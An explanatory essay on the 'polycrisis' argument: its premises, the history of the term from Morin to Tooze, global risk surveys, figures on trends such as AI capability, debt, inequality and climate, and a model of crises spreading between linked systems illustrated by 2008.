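# The argument that technological, economic and social trends could converge into a crisis

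## What the claim says and where it comes from

A number of historians, political scientists and complexity researchers argue that the world's gravest problems no longer occur one at a time. Their lists differ but often include rivalry between great powers, fast-moving artificial intelligence, inequality, distrust, debt and climate change. They agree more on how these trends interact. Each trend, they say, makes some of the others worse, and together they could cause a disaster that no single trend would cause alone. The usual name for this is *polycrisis*, a word that the French sociologist Edgar Morin and his co-author Anne Brigitte Kern used in print in 1993 and that newspapers and policy conferences took up in 2022 and 2023.

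### The argument as a chain of premises

People who make the argument seldom set it out step by step. In its strong form it needs five premises:

1. Several harmful trends are worsening in the same period.
2. These trends affect one another.
3. Together they weaken the ability of governments and populations to respond jointly.
4. Past some point the damage sustains itself, so that crises go on producing crises without any new push from outside.
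5. That point could come within about a decade.

A reader can test each premise separately, which matters because the conclusion needs all of them. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give all five together only about a 33 percent chance.

If one premise fails, a weaker conclusion can still hold. If the trends worsen but do not affect one another, governments face a long list of separate problems, which is unpleasant but familiar, and progress on one is not undone by the others. If pressure makes states cooperate more readily, as a shared enemy or epidemic sometimes does, the worsening trends prompt some of the cooperation needed to address them. If there is no point beyond which the crisis sustains itself, the world could still go through a series of linked disasters, but each series would eventually end. If only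 the ten-year horizon is dropped, the argument becomes a warning about the century, with more time to act.

### Three things called convergence

Much of the quarrel over the argument comes from one word doing three jobs. A household shows the difference.

If a family's boiler fails in the same week that a thief takes a bicycle from the yard, the two losses coincide in time but are otherwise unconnected. The family has no reason to expect another theft the next time the boiler fails.

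Suppose a pipe bursts and the car battery dies on the first night of a hard frost. The frost caused both failures. Mending the pipe does nothing for the battery, but the family should expect both to fail again in the next frost. Insulating the pipe and keeping the car in a garage would have prevented both.

Suppose a car needs a new battery and its owner can't afford one. The owner misses three shifts, loses the job and falls behind on the rent. A loan for the battery on the first day would have prevented the job loss and the missed rent, which is why people who think one crisis can cause another care so much about acting early and in the right place.

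Strictly used, *convergence* means that several harmful trends worsen in the same period and affect one another. Coincidence does not qualify, and neither does a shared cause unless its effects also act on each other. Because a shared cause also makes crises cluster, clustering can rule out pure chance at most. To show convergence, a researcher also has to trace how one crisis worsened the next.

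### The basic terms

The 2008 financial crisis illustrates most of the terms. For years beforehand, banks had bought securities built on overpriced American mortgages and tied their balance sheets to one another. A slow pressure like this, which weakens a system over years, is a *stress*. Rising public debt and falling trust are other examples. The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the *trigger*, a sudden event that pushes a weakened system into crisis. The frozen credit, lost jobs and lost homes that followed were the *crisis*, a sudden change that seriously harms many people in a short time. The slow build-up matters because a well-capitalised banking system might have absorbed the same bankruptcy. *Resilience* is a system's ability to take a shock and keep or regain its functions.

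Scholars define "crisis" differently. Some use the word for the dangerous period before any harm occurs. By that definition, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended without a war, is a textbook case, but under the harm-based definition it was a near miss. An advantage of the harm-based definition is that outsiders can check whether an event meets it by looking at deaths, incomes or displaced people.

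In a *cascade*, one crisis sets off another, which sets off a third. A *polycrisis* is a broader category in which crises in several systems, such as finance, food supply and public health, are causally linked, so that their combined harm differs from the sum of the harms each would cause separately. The links may form a chain, a loop or a more complex network.

A *coordination failure* is an outcome that leaves everyone worse off because each party acts on its own incentives or cannot rely on the others. In a bank run, each depositor who expects the rest to withdraw does best to withdraw first, so a sound bank fails even though every customer wanted it to survive. Governments face the same problem when each would gain from joint restraint on weapons or emissions but none trusts the others to hold back. The premise about weakened collective response is, in effect, that such failures become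 more common as the other trends worsen.

The term *critical mass* comes from nuclear physics, where it means the amount of uranium or similar metal needed for a chain reaction to keep itself going. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape through the surface of the metal, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. If each split causes on average fewer than one further split, the reaction dies out, however large the first burst. If it causes exactly one, the reaction keeps itself going, and above one it grows. A bigger lump of metal raises the average because fewer neutrons escape before hitting a nucleus.

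In the analogy, crises take the place of splitting nuclei. The *reproduction number*, epidemiologists' term for new infections per case, becomes the average number of further crises that one crisis directly sets off, and a society reaches critical mass when that number is one. Denser links between countries and markets act like the extra metal, since they give a shock more chances to set off another crisis. Cash reserves, grain stores and competent officials absorb shocks as some materials absorb neutrons. The analogy is weakest in its arithmetic, because a lump of uranium holds so many identical nuclei that the average is exact, whereas large crises are few and no two are alike. Harm also doesn't depend on reaching the threshold, since a chain that stops after two links can still kill millions.

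### From Morin to Davos

Morin had written about crisis since the 1970s, when he proposed a "crisology", a general theory of crises. The word polycrisis appeared in *Terre-Patrie*, his 1993 book with Kern. In the chapter that introduces it, available in Spanish as *La agonia planetaria*, Morin and Kern (1993) try to rank the world's problems and fail. Their best candidate for first place is the uncontrolled advance of science and technology, which helped cause the population boom and the ecological threat. But they argue that mastering technology would not by itself solve either problem, or cure the narrow specialised thinking that stops people from seeing the connections. They conclude that there are several vital problems and that their entanglement is the most vital of all.

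Their clearest case is Eastern Europe after communism, where crises of politics, the economy and nationality worsened one another. Hardship favoured nationalist hysteria, and the two together favoured new dictatorships. Morin and Kern also ask whether the world has already crossed a "critical threshold" of acceleration, an early idea related to critical mass, but they leave the question open. They think runaway change might also produce a transformation for the better, provided that the forces of control and regulation prevail.

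The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon came to a similar view by a different route. In *Synchronous Failure*, a speech from around the end of 2002, he named five "tectonic stresses": population growth, environmental damage, scarce energy, disease and the gap between rich and poor. He added two "multipliers" that amplified them, the world's growing connectedness and the growing power of small groups to destroy. He feared that because the stresses were simultaneous, institutions might be unable to keep up with events, and several stresses might reach breaking point together and cause failures to spread through tightly linked systems.

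Homer-Dixon drew on the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who had found that revolutions break out when the state, the elites and the populace are all in distress at once. Extending this finding to the whole planet is a large step, because Goldstone studied individual states and the world has no single government to overthrow. Homer-Dixon put the chance of such a convergence at perhaps 5, 10 or 15 percent "in the next decades", which was a guess by his own account and covers a longer period than the ten years of the strong argument. His list left out great-power rivalry, which is now near the top of most lists, and he counted the broad agreement among the great powers as one of the things going well.

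By 2015 Homer-Dixon had developed the speech into a theory with ten co-authors, many of them ecologists and earth scientists. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues describe three stages in *Synchronous Failure*, which shares its main title with the speech. First, stresses combine to shift the behaviour of one system. Then shifts in several systems interact to make a much larger crisis. Finally, that crisis spreads across further boundaries until it is global. They use the financial, energy and food crises of 2008 and 2009 as cases.

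Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, borrowed "polycrisis" from Morin in 2016 to describe Europe's overlapping troubles. The word became attached to the theory in 2022, when the economic historian Adam Tooze made it famous after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In his newspaper column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis*, Tooze (2022) illustrates the idea with the bond market panic that had just brought down a British government. He writes that the panic was ordinary market discipline, but that the market was already nervous because of a huge energy subsidy bill resulting from the war and the Bank of England's plan to sell bonds it had bought during the pandemic.

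Tooze did the most to spread the word "polycrisis", but he does not predict the self-sustaining breakdown that many readers now associate with it. His version is milder than the strong argument in this respect, but gloomier about solutions. He argues that people who worried about crisis in the 1970s could still blame a single cause, such as late capitalism or too much growth, and so hope for a single cure. He thinks this hope has gone, along with the expectation of one climactic crisis. He foresees a "tightrope walk with no end", in which each success at crisis management leaves the underlying trends to build up further. In an interview that the World Economic Forum (2023) published, he also described the polycrisis as partly the experience of policymakers, businesspeople and families who see unrelated troubles pile up. People can have this experience even where the causal links between the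 troubles are thin, so it is weak evidence for those links.

Homer-Dixon and his colleagues made a stronger claim, that today's crises are probably connected. In *What Happens When a Cascade of Crises Collide?*, an article from late 2022, Homer-Dixon and the earth scientist Johan Rockström call the likelihood of coincidence "vanishingly small" and suspect that hidden links are causing many risks to "go critical" at nearly the same time. They object to the image of a "perfect storm", a rare meeting of bad conditions that soon passes, because it makes the crises seem a temporary coincidence. Sebastian Junger's 1997 book about a shipwreck made the phrase popular. In one loop they propose, a hotter climate slows growth and widens inequality in poor countries, which leads to extremism, and extremism worsens climate change because divided countries cannot agree to cut emissions.

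But they give no calculation for "vanishingly small", and they later concede that nobody knows whether the synchronisation is happening, since experts on each risk seldom study the others. The two forces they blame for worsening risks, humanity's consumption of resources and its greater connectivity, also act on many risks at once. So part of what they describe could be a common cause, like the frost that bursts the pipe and kills the battery, and rejecting the perfect storm doesn't rule that out.

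The World Economic Forum then used the word to advertise its 2023 risk report, with headlines such as "Welcome to the Age of the Polycrisis", according to Aeon's *the case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times*. A backlash followed within days. The historian Niall Ferguson told an audience at Davos, the Forum's meeting of political and business leaders in Switzerland each January, that the polycrisis was an illusion. The columnist Gideon Rachman asked whether the word meant anything beyond many bad things happening together. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood replied in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* that most people at Davos had used the word as a fashionable substitute for "perfect storm", but that it deserved a stricter meaning.

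The word "polycrisis" spread despite its looser use. Mesnil-Duprat (2026), in *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, a preprint on the history of the term, counts fewer than 100 mentions a year on Google Scholar before 2020 and more than 7,600 in 2025. Among 257 academic texts that Mesnil-Duprat coded by hand, all of those from 1993 to 2006 cited Morin, but only 6 percent of those from 2022 to 2024 did. Tooze had credited Morin in his column, but in *Polycrisis revisited*, a newsletter from September 2025, he writes that he himself "coined the phrase" in 2022 to describe the moment. That same month, Morin and Pedretti (2025) restated the idea in *Polycrisis merits renewed ethos* as a cascade in which climate change displaces people, migration feeds xenophobia and nationalism, and these weaken the global cooperation that might have slowed the ecological damage.

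### How bad the feared disaster would be

These writers envisage very different outcomes. The mildest is a lasting fall in living standards. Homer-Dixon and Rockström note that average human life expectancy fell from about 72.6 years in 2019 to just under 71 in 2021, the first decline since the United Nations began its tables in 1950. They also think that some places could collapse outright, and suggest that Haiti may have been doing so. Homer-Dixon spoke of a sudden breakdown of global institutions and social order. Morin and Kern imagine a planetary Middle Ages of regional wars and recurring crises and, worse still, the self-destruction of humanity, which nuclear weapons make possible.

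Researchers who study extreme risks often reserve the word "catastrophic" for events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, which today would mean more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed around 3 percent of the people then alive. Writers on the polycrisis seldom say how severe a crisis they mean, and a common academic definition requires only that the entangled crises "significantly degrade humanity's prospects". Without a stated severity, a probability means little, because a 15 percent chance of a decade of stagnation would surprise few economists, while the same chance of 800 million deaths would be a top political priority. Some writers avoid the difficulty by treating convergence as a *risk factor*, a condition that makes disaster more likely but is not itself the disaster.

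Three views build on the premises but differ on where the main danger lies. In the first, it lies in the links between systems such as finance, food and climate, through which crises set one another off. In the second, it lies within individual societies, where popular misery, rivalry within the elite and strained state finances build towards breakdown. In the third, the danger is that technology, above all AI, advances faster than rivals can coordinate. Their critics deny that the trends are converging. The disagreement is over four questions: whether shocks occur together more often than chance predicts, whether there is a threshold beyond which crises sustain one another, whether societies coordinate better or worse under pressure, and how well anyone can forecast a converging crisis.

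## The trends most often cited

The argument's first premise is that several harmful trends are worsening at the same time. Checking this requires a list of trends and at least one figure for each. Many organisations publish such lists. Two of the most recent come from opinion surveys, and another comes from a review of existing risk reports.

### Who compiled the lists, and how

The best-known survey of these trends is the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the Forum asked people in its network about 33 risks. It received 1,564 replies and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and people who spent less than two minutes on the questions. Of those respondents, 38 percent came from business, 24 percent from universities, 13 percent from civil society, and about 10 percent each from governments and international organisations.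 Only 11 percent were under 30. Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the report ranks the risks by their average scores. Respondents also picked the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

The United Nations published its second *Global Risk Report* on 15 September 2026. It draws on a survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries, from government, business, universities, civil society and international bodies. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Respondents judged how likely and severe each of 28 risks was, how soon it might arrive and how ready international institutions were to deal with it.

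The other list comes from the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre that Homer-Dixon founded. For *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) reviewed risk reports published by banks, international bodies and universities, rather than conducting a poll, and reorganised the contents around the distinction between stresses and triggers. They write that most such reports mix sudden events with slow processes and confuse what might happen with what is already happening. The Forum's list, for example, ranks the bursting of an asset bubble, which is an event, against inequality, which is a condition.

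The Cascade list includes a stress only if it spans several continents or affects most of humanity, and fourteen qualify. Lawrence and his colleagues identify which of nine systems, including food, energy, health and world order, each stress weakens. Climate heating, for example, weakens six.

The table groups the entries on the three lists by trend. "None" means that a list has no separate entry for the trend, although another entry may mention it. A few UN entries follow the wording of the first edition of the *UN Global Risk Report*, which used data from 2024.

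| Trend | World Economic Forum | United Nations | Cascade Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On all three lists** | | | |
| Great-power rivalry and war | Geoeconomic confrontation; state-based armed conflict | Geopolitical tensions; large-scale war | Geopolitical transition |
| Artificial intelligence | Adverse outcomes of AI | AI and frontier technologies | Propagation of AI |
| Inequality | Inequality | Inequality | Economic inequality |
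| Polarisation and distrust | Societal polarisation; misinformation | Misinformation; breakdown of the rule of law | Ideological fragmentation; political-institutional decay |
| Debt and financial instability | Debt; asset bubble burst | Global financial crisis | Economic headwinds; financial interconnectedness |
| Climate change | Extreme weather; critical change to Earth systems | Inaction on climate change | Climate heating |
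| Loss of nature, pollution | Biodiversity loss; pollution | Biodiversity decline; large-scale pollution | Ecological degradation; toxicity |
| Pandemics | Infectious diseases | New pandemic | Zoonotic disease transfer |
| **On two lists** | | | |
| Biotechnology and biological weapons | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | Biorisks | None |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber insecurity | Cybersecurity breakdown | None (part of the AI entry) |
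| Forced migration | Involuntary migration or displacement | Mass movement of people | None |
| **On one list** | | | |
| Ageing | None (nearest: labour shortages) | None | Demographic divergence |
| Fragile food production | None | None | Industrial food production |
| Engineering of the climate | None | Geo-engineering disasters | None |

Eight families of trends are on all three lists. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. Lawrence and his colleagues worked from existing risk reports, so some overlap was built in. The Forum and the UN also drew on similar people, who read much the same news.

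Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole produce quite different lists. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong*, part of a running literature review on societal collapse, describes Sepasspour's review of 31 books and seven reports. The dangers they mentioned most often were artificial intelligence, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and comets, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Inequality, debt and polarisation are missing. They seldom kill people directly on that scale, and they belong on the other lists mainly as risk factors.

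The same review describes a much longer catalogue, in which Tähtinen and colleagues identified 153 possible crises from 1,714 documents and interviews with 54 experts. Even in a world that was improving on the whole, some of the 153 would be getting worse at any given time, and a writer could collect those into an alarming list. The first premise therefore requires the worsening trends to be ones that someone had reason to single out beforehand.

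### What the respondents said

In the Forum's survey, 18 percent of respondents chose geoeconomic confrontation as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026. The term covers states' use of tariffs, sanctions, investment controls and supply chains as weapons. War between or involving states came second with 14 percent, and extreme weather came third with 8 percent.

Geoeconomic confrontation also ranked first for severity over two years, but it fell to 19th over ten. According to the World Economic Forum, it was the only one of the 33 risks whose severity score respondents expected to improve in the long run. That expectation conflicts with the strong version of the argument, in which rivalry keeps intensifying along with the other trends. Most writers on the polycrisis would disagree with the Forum's respondents.

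The World Economic Forum's survey ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th among risks over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the biggest climb of any risk. The Forum attributes the low two-year ranking to respondents seeing the harm as distant or already counting it under other headings, such as misinformation and war. Environmental risks take the top three places over ten years, with extreme weather first.

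Half of the Forum's respondents expected the next two years to be "turbulent" or "stormy", the labels for an elevated or looming risk of global catastrophe. This was up 14 percentage points from a year earlier. For the next ten years the share was 57 percent, down five points from the year before. Only 1 percent expected calm over either period.

In a World Economic Forum survey of 934 people, inequality ranked as the most interconnected risk for the second year running, with economic downturn close behind. The Forum showed each respondent ten randomly chosen risks and asked which other risks, up to five, each one would be likely to trigger. According to the methods appendix, a risk's influence is a count of its links in both directions, so inequality could score highly because respondents think it causes many other problems or because they think many other problems cause it. Reducing inequality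 would help with much else if it is mainly a cause, but would leave most of the other problems in place if it is mainly a result.

The most quoted figures of the year come from the UN survey, in which 36 percent of respondents were reported to expect large-scale war within one year and 76 percent within seven. In the fuller account in allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), which carries the UN's own news story, the 36 percent are those who think the *effects* of such a war could reach a significant share of humanity within a year. Someone could agree with that because they expect a regional war to raise food or fuel prices, without expecting a world war.

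*대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports on a survey in which respondents rated inaction on climate change as the most important risk. War ranked fourth in importance and fifth in imminence, but it had climbed 16 places in the imminence ranking in two years, more than any other risk. It was also the only risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures: importance, imminence, links with other risks and lack of preparation.

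Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports on a survey in which AI and other frontier technologies rose five places in importance, to 12th. Respondents also thought international institutions were less prepared for technological risks than for any other kind. Of the 28 risks, AI ranked 24th for preparedness and cybersecurity breakdown 26th.

### Why a ranking of worry is not a measure of danger

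The UN's authors write that their rankings "measure perceptions of risk", and there are several reasons to take them at their word.

Risk rankings depend heavily on the survey question. In the same World Economic Forum survey, AI ranked eighth when respondents picked the likeliest source of a crisis in 2026 and 30th when they scored severity over two years. Both rankings can be valid, because asking people to pick a single risk favors one that a minority feels strongly about, even if that minority is only 4 percent of the sample, as it was here. Averaging severity scores favors risks that everyone finds moderately serious.

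Danger also depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Suppose that over the next decade a new kind of pandemic has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people, and heatwaves have a 90 percent chance of killing half a million. The expected toll is a million deaths from the pandemic and 450,000 from the heatwaves, so the pandemic is the greater danger despite being less likely. The Forum asked people for the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk but left them to decide how much to lower the score of a severe but unlikely one, so two respondents with identical beliefs could give that pandemic a 2 and a 7.

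Risks can also move in the rankings without becoming more or less dangerous. Six years after Covid-19, new pandemics and biological risks each fell eight places in importance in the UN survey, to 20th and 19th. Biodiversity decline fell 17 places in the ranking by imminence. These dangers had not diminished in the two years between surveys. Other risks had received more news coverage, and when one risk rises in a ranking, another must fall. The UN cautions that a lower place means only that a risk has become less visible, and that less visible risks often lose funding. That loss of funding can eventually make the risks themselves worse.

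Respondents also know little about most of the entries. A trade official may have a well-founded view on tariffs but a far weaker one on viruses or AI, and the Forum weights all her answers equally. Official attention can be lopsided too. For a 2020 paper that the Existential Crunch review also describes, Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69 percent of the explicit mentions of threats to human existence, while AI and synthetic biology hardly came up.

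The survey data on links between risks are also hard to interpret because the UN's respondents, taken together, identified almost every possible link. They reported 705 connections among the 28 risks, which is 93 percent of the 756 possible if a link from risk A to risk B counts separately from a link from B to A. A total that high could mean that the risks really are that interconnected, or only that people can always think of a connection when asked. The relative strength of the links is more useful. The strongest, as might be expected, ran from geopolitical tension to large-scale war.

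The surveys are a good measure of what influential people believe, but tracking the trends themselves requires other data. The beliefs still matter because many respondents will plan around them. In the Forum's survey, 68 percent expect a fragmented world in which powers contest the rules, and only 6 percent expect a revival of the US-led order.

### The trends in figures

**Great-power rivalry and war.** *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2024* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2024. This was 9.4 percent more than in 2023 after inflation, the steepest annual rise since at least the end of the cold war. *Conflict Trends* (Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2025) counts 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946. Most of them were fought inside a single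 country, so the count is only indirect evidence about relations between the great powers. The UN's respondents blame rising tension on shortages of resources, economic fragmentation, disinformation and weaker international institutions, which ties this trend to at least three others in the table.

**AI capability.** METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates the length of the longest tasks an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the figure at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for its Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. By May, METR had rated an early version of a newer Anthropic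 model at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. No other trend in this section has moved as fast. Lawrence and his colleagues link AI to lost jobs, cyberattacks, misinformation, demand for energy and arms races. The argument about technology depends mostly on the link to arms races.

**Jobs and inequality.** Economists have looked to young workers for the first effects of AI on employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) estimate that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their August update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the gap is so far limited to one age group in some occupations.

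The *World Inequality Report 2026* (Chancel, Piketty and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the richest 0.001 percent of adults, fewer than 60,000 people, have increased their share of the world's wealth from almost 4 percent in 1995 to more than 6 percent. Income inequality between countries, however, has fallen. The report's 2022 edition found that the ratio of average incomes in the richest tenth of countries to those in the poorest half fell from around 50 to a little under 40 over two decades, mostly because large poor countries grew quickly. Inequality within countries widened over the same period. Writers who link inequality to unrest usually mean the gap within countries, since people compare themselves with their neighbours and vote in national elections. The improvement between countries does little to ease their concern, but it complicates any claim that inequality is getting worse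 everywhere.

**Polarisation and distrust.** Americans' trust in the federal government has clearly fallen. The Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government: 1958-2025* (2025) reported that 17 percent trusted it to do what is right always or most of the time, down from about three-quarters in 1958. Trends elsewhere are mixed. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. It found that trust in parliaments, governments and parties had fallen in many democracies, but that trust in the police, the courts and the civil service was stable or rising.

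This distinction matters for the premise about weakened collective response. Lawrence and his colleagues argue that polarisation undermines cooperation on climate, health and the economy, and that distrust makes shared problems harder to solve. If people have lost faith mainly in politicians, agreeing on a new treaty or tax becomes harder. But a health service or police force that people still trust can continue to handle an emergency, so a society's response may be damaged less than the fall in political trust suggests. The Valgarðsson data also end just before the pandemic, so they don't cover an emergency that tested this.

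**Public debt and asset prices.** The International Monetary Fund (2025), in its October *Fiscal Monitor*, projected that public debt worldwide would pass 100 percent of annual economic output by 2029, its highest level since 1948. Debt is a concern mostly because it could limit how governments respond to the next emergency. A horizon scan by 32 scientists, summarised by Existential Crunch, lists growing government debt, declining trust and political instability as reasons why states are losing the capacity to provide services and respond to catastrophes. High debt does not lead to a crisis on any fixed schedule, and Japan has owed more than twice its annual output for over a decade without defaulting. The Forum's respondents ranked the bursting of an asset bubble 18th, up seven places in a year, which suggests that they had become less confident in high share prices.

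**Climate change.** The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* put greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at a record 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 2.3 percent more than in 2023. It projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. Changes in method account for only part of that fall. A writer can therefore accurately cite either rising emissions or a falling projection of warming.

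People mostly link climate change to the other trends through politics. The same horizon scan describes much the same loop between climate change and political extremism as Homer-Dixon and Rockström do. The effect of politics on climate change is easier to document than the reverse. Down To Earth's *Extreme weather events world's most severe long-term risk* (2026) notes that the United States, under Donald Trump, has pulled out of the UN's framework convention on climate change and several other international organisations.

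**Biotechnology.** No one has yet caused an engineered pandemic, so good figures are scarce, and the available data concern who could attempt one. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tested virologists and AI models on practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists correctly answered 22 percent of questions in their own specialities, while o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 44 percent. Many newer models have been released since. Making a virus is harder than troubleshooting on paper because it also takes manual skill, materials and time, so the result shows that one barrier is falling but does not measure the others. This is the clearest case on the list of one trend feeding another, since the progress came from AI rather than biology. Oddly, given this link, respondents to the UN survey moved AI up and biological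 risks down.

**Ageing** is the slowest of these trends and the easiest to predict. In its *Employment Outlook 2025*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (2025), a group of mostly rich countries, calculated that its members had 31 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2023, and it expects 52 by 2060. Those who will be over 65 by then are already adults, so only migration, death rates and future births can change the figure much. A British Ministry of Defence study of trends to 2055, described by Existential Crunch, lists demographic pressure among its six main drivers of global change. Lawrence and his colleagues describe a double burden, in which rich countries run short of workers while poorer ones have many young people with bad prospects, and closed borders stop those young people from moving to where workers are needed.

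Ageing adds to public debt, because fewer taxpayers have to support more pensions and medical care. But it could also make job losses from AI easier to manage. If AI replaces many workers in the coming decades, a country with a shrinking workforce will have fewer people to find new work for, and the extra output could help pay for its pensioners. The three lists describe how trends aggravate one another but include little on how they might offset one another, which matters just as much to whether they converge.

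## The view that crises in linked systems set one another off

Homer-Dixon and the researchers around his Cascade Institute give the most detailed account of how trouble in one part of the world becomes trouble in another, which a list of worsening trends leaves unexplained. *Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) starts with a model of how a single system falls into crisis, then describes how crises spread from one system to another. A system here is a connected set of people, institutions and physical things that does a particular job worldwide, such as producing food or moving money. A journal published a revised version of the paper in 2024.

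### How one system falls into crisis

Some proponents of this view picture a system as a ball lying in a hollow. The ball's position stands for the system's current state, such as a mix of prices, debts and employment. Small disturbances keep jostling the ball, and the slopes roll it back. The slopes stand for the feedbacks that correct disturbances, as when high wheat prices lead farmers to sow more wheat, which brings the price down.

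A stress makes the hollow shallower. The ball may hardly move while this happens, so the system can look healthy until a trigger knocks the ball out with a push that a deeper hollow would have absorbed. Stresses are fairly predictable but triggers mostly are not, so on this model, analysts might learn which systems are fragile without being able to say when they will break.

The crisis lasts until the ball settles, either back in its old hollow or in a new one. If the old hollow is still shallow, the next push may dislodge the ball again. A new hollow may be worse than the old one. Slavery was a stable system that caused immense suffering for centuries, so in this model it was a harm but not a crisis. After 2008, on this account, the world economy settled into weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, and stayed there until Covid-19.

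Lawrence and colleagues treat stress and trigger as multiplied together, so a crisis needs both. This can't be true of every trigger, since a large enough asteroid would wreck even a society under no stress. The claim is more plausible for ordinary bankruptcies and droughts, which do little damage in some years and a great deal in others.

Measurement is a harder problem. In the 2015 theory, Homer-Dixon and his co-authors write that a system breaks when the ratio of stress to coping capacity exceeds one, provided that someone can measure the two independently. Nobody can do this for most systems, so an analyst can always conclude after a collapse that the stress must have been too great, but can't use the model to predict one.

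### How trouble crosses between systems

The three links in the model come from ecology. Researchers had compared thirty kinds of abrupt change in ecosystems and asked how one might bring on another. Lawrence and his co-authors apply the same three links to human affairs.

A **common stress** is a slow pressure that weakens several systems. As a population ages, for example, hospitals have more patients and there are fewer workers to pay for their care, so health care and public finances both become more fragile. A common stress alone does not amount to convergence, because the systems it weakens don't have to harm each other. The 2024 version adds the **common trigger**, a sudden event that affects several systems. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed, for example, disrupted energy and food at the same time.

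In a **domino effect**, a crisis in one system adds to the stresses on another or triggers a crisis in it. During the pandemic, governments spent heavily to keep households and firms afloat, which helped set off inflation.

In a **feedback between systems**, the effects return to their source. Covid patients overwhelmed hospitals, which could then do less to contain Covid. Lawrence and colleagues describe a larger loop in which economic turmoil helps populist leaders into power. These leaders weaken the courts and cut ties with the world economy, which deepens the turmoil, and then blame foreigners for it. The paper names Venezuela, Turkey, Sri Lanka and four other countries where this has happened in the past decade. It does not compare them with countries where the loop broke, such as Poland, where voters removed a nationalist government in 2023 after a spell of double-digit inflation.

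The remedy depends on how the crises are linked. A government can interrupt a domino effect with a buffer, such as a grain reserve. In a feedback loop, it may have to deal with both crises together, because each keeps undoing progress on the other.

### The crises of 2008 and 2009

Most accounts of the 2008 crash begin with American mortgages. Homer-Dixon and his co-authors add oil, which rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 by mid-year, then fell below $50 by the end of the year. They argue that finance and energy had been straining each other for two decades. Cheap credit paid for rapid growth in Asia, which raised demand for oil while many older fields were in decline. Cheap oil had also made long-distance supply chains affordable, and these bound national economies together.

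In their account, the two strained systems interacted in the outer suburbs of California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida. Many home buyers there had precarious finances and commutes of two hours or more. When petrol passed $4 a gallon in June 2008, more of them defaulted, and the securities built on their mortgages lost value. Lehman Brothers failed in September. Banks then stopped dealing with one another because none could tell what the others' assets were worth, and world trade collapsed.

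The timing counts against petrol as the trigger. American house prices had been falling since 2006, and several mortgage lenders had failed in 2007, when petrol was well below $4. Homer-Dixon and his co-authors concede that researchers don't agree on what the trigger was. Their best evidence comes from the economist James Hamilton, who found that in five metropolitan areas in 2007, house prices fell in districts with long commutes but held up near the centre. Foreclosures also rose with distance from the centre. These patterns fit the more modest claim that expensive fuel worsened a mortgage crisis already under way, but they also fit the possibility that builders and lenders had been most reckless at the edges of cities.

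The last step in this sequence does not fit the theory, because the financial crisis ended the oil shock. As the world economy shrank, falling demand cut the price of oil by nearly $100 a barrel in three months. Lawrence and colleagues accept that one crisis can dampen another but think this happens occasionally.

Food is a stronger example. Average world food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and mid-2008. Higher oil prices made it more expensive to run tractors and make fertiliser, and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel instead of food. A 2005 American law also encouraged this by requiring fuel companies to blend in biofuel. Grain stocks were low and Australia was in a long drought. Then Brazil, India, Vietnam and others banned food exports. Each ban protected consumers at home but raised prices everywhere else, which gave other governments a reason to do the same. This coordination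 failure spread hunger faster than the drought alone would have. Riots broke out in dozens of poor countries, including Egypt, Bangladesh and Cameroon.

The steps from oil to food to riots are well documented, although researchers still disagree about whether speculators made the price rise worse. Recovery was quick because high prices made planting profitable, and the main wheat and maize exporters increased food production by 25 to 30 percent the following year.

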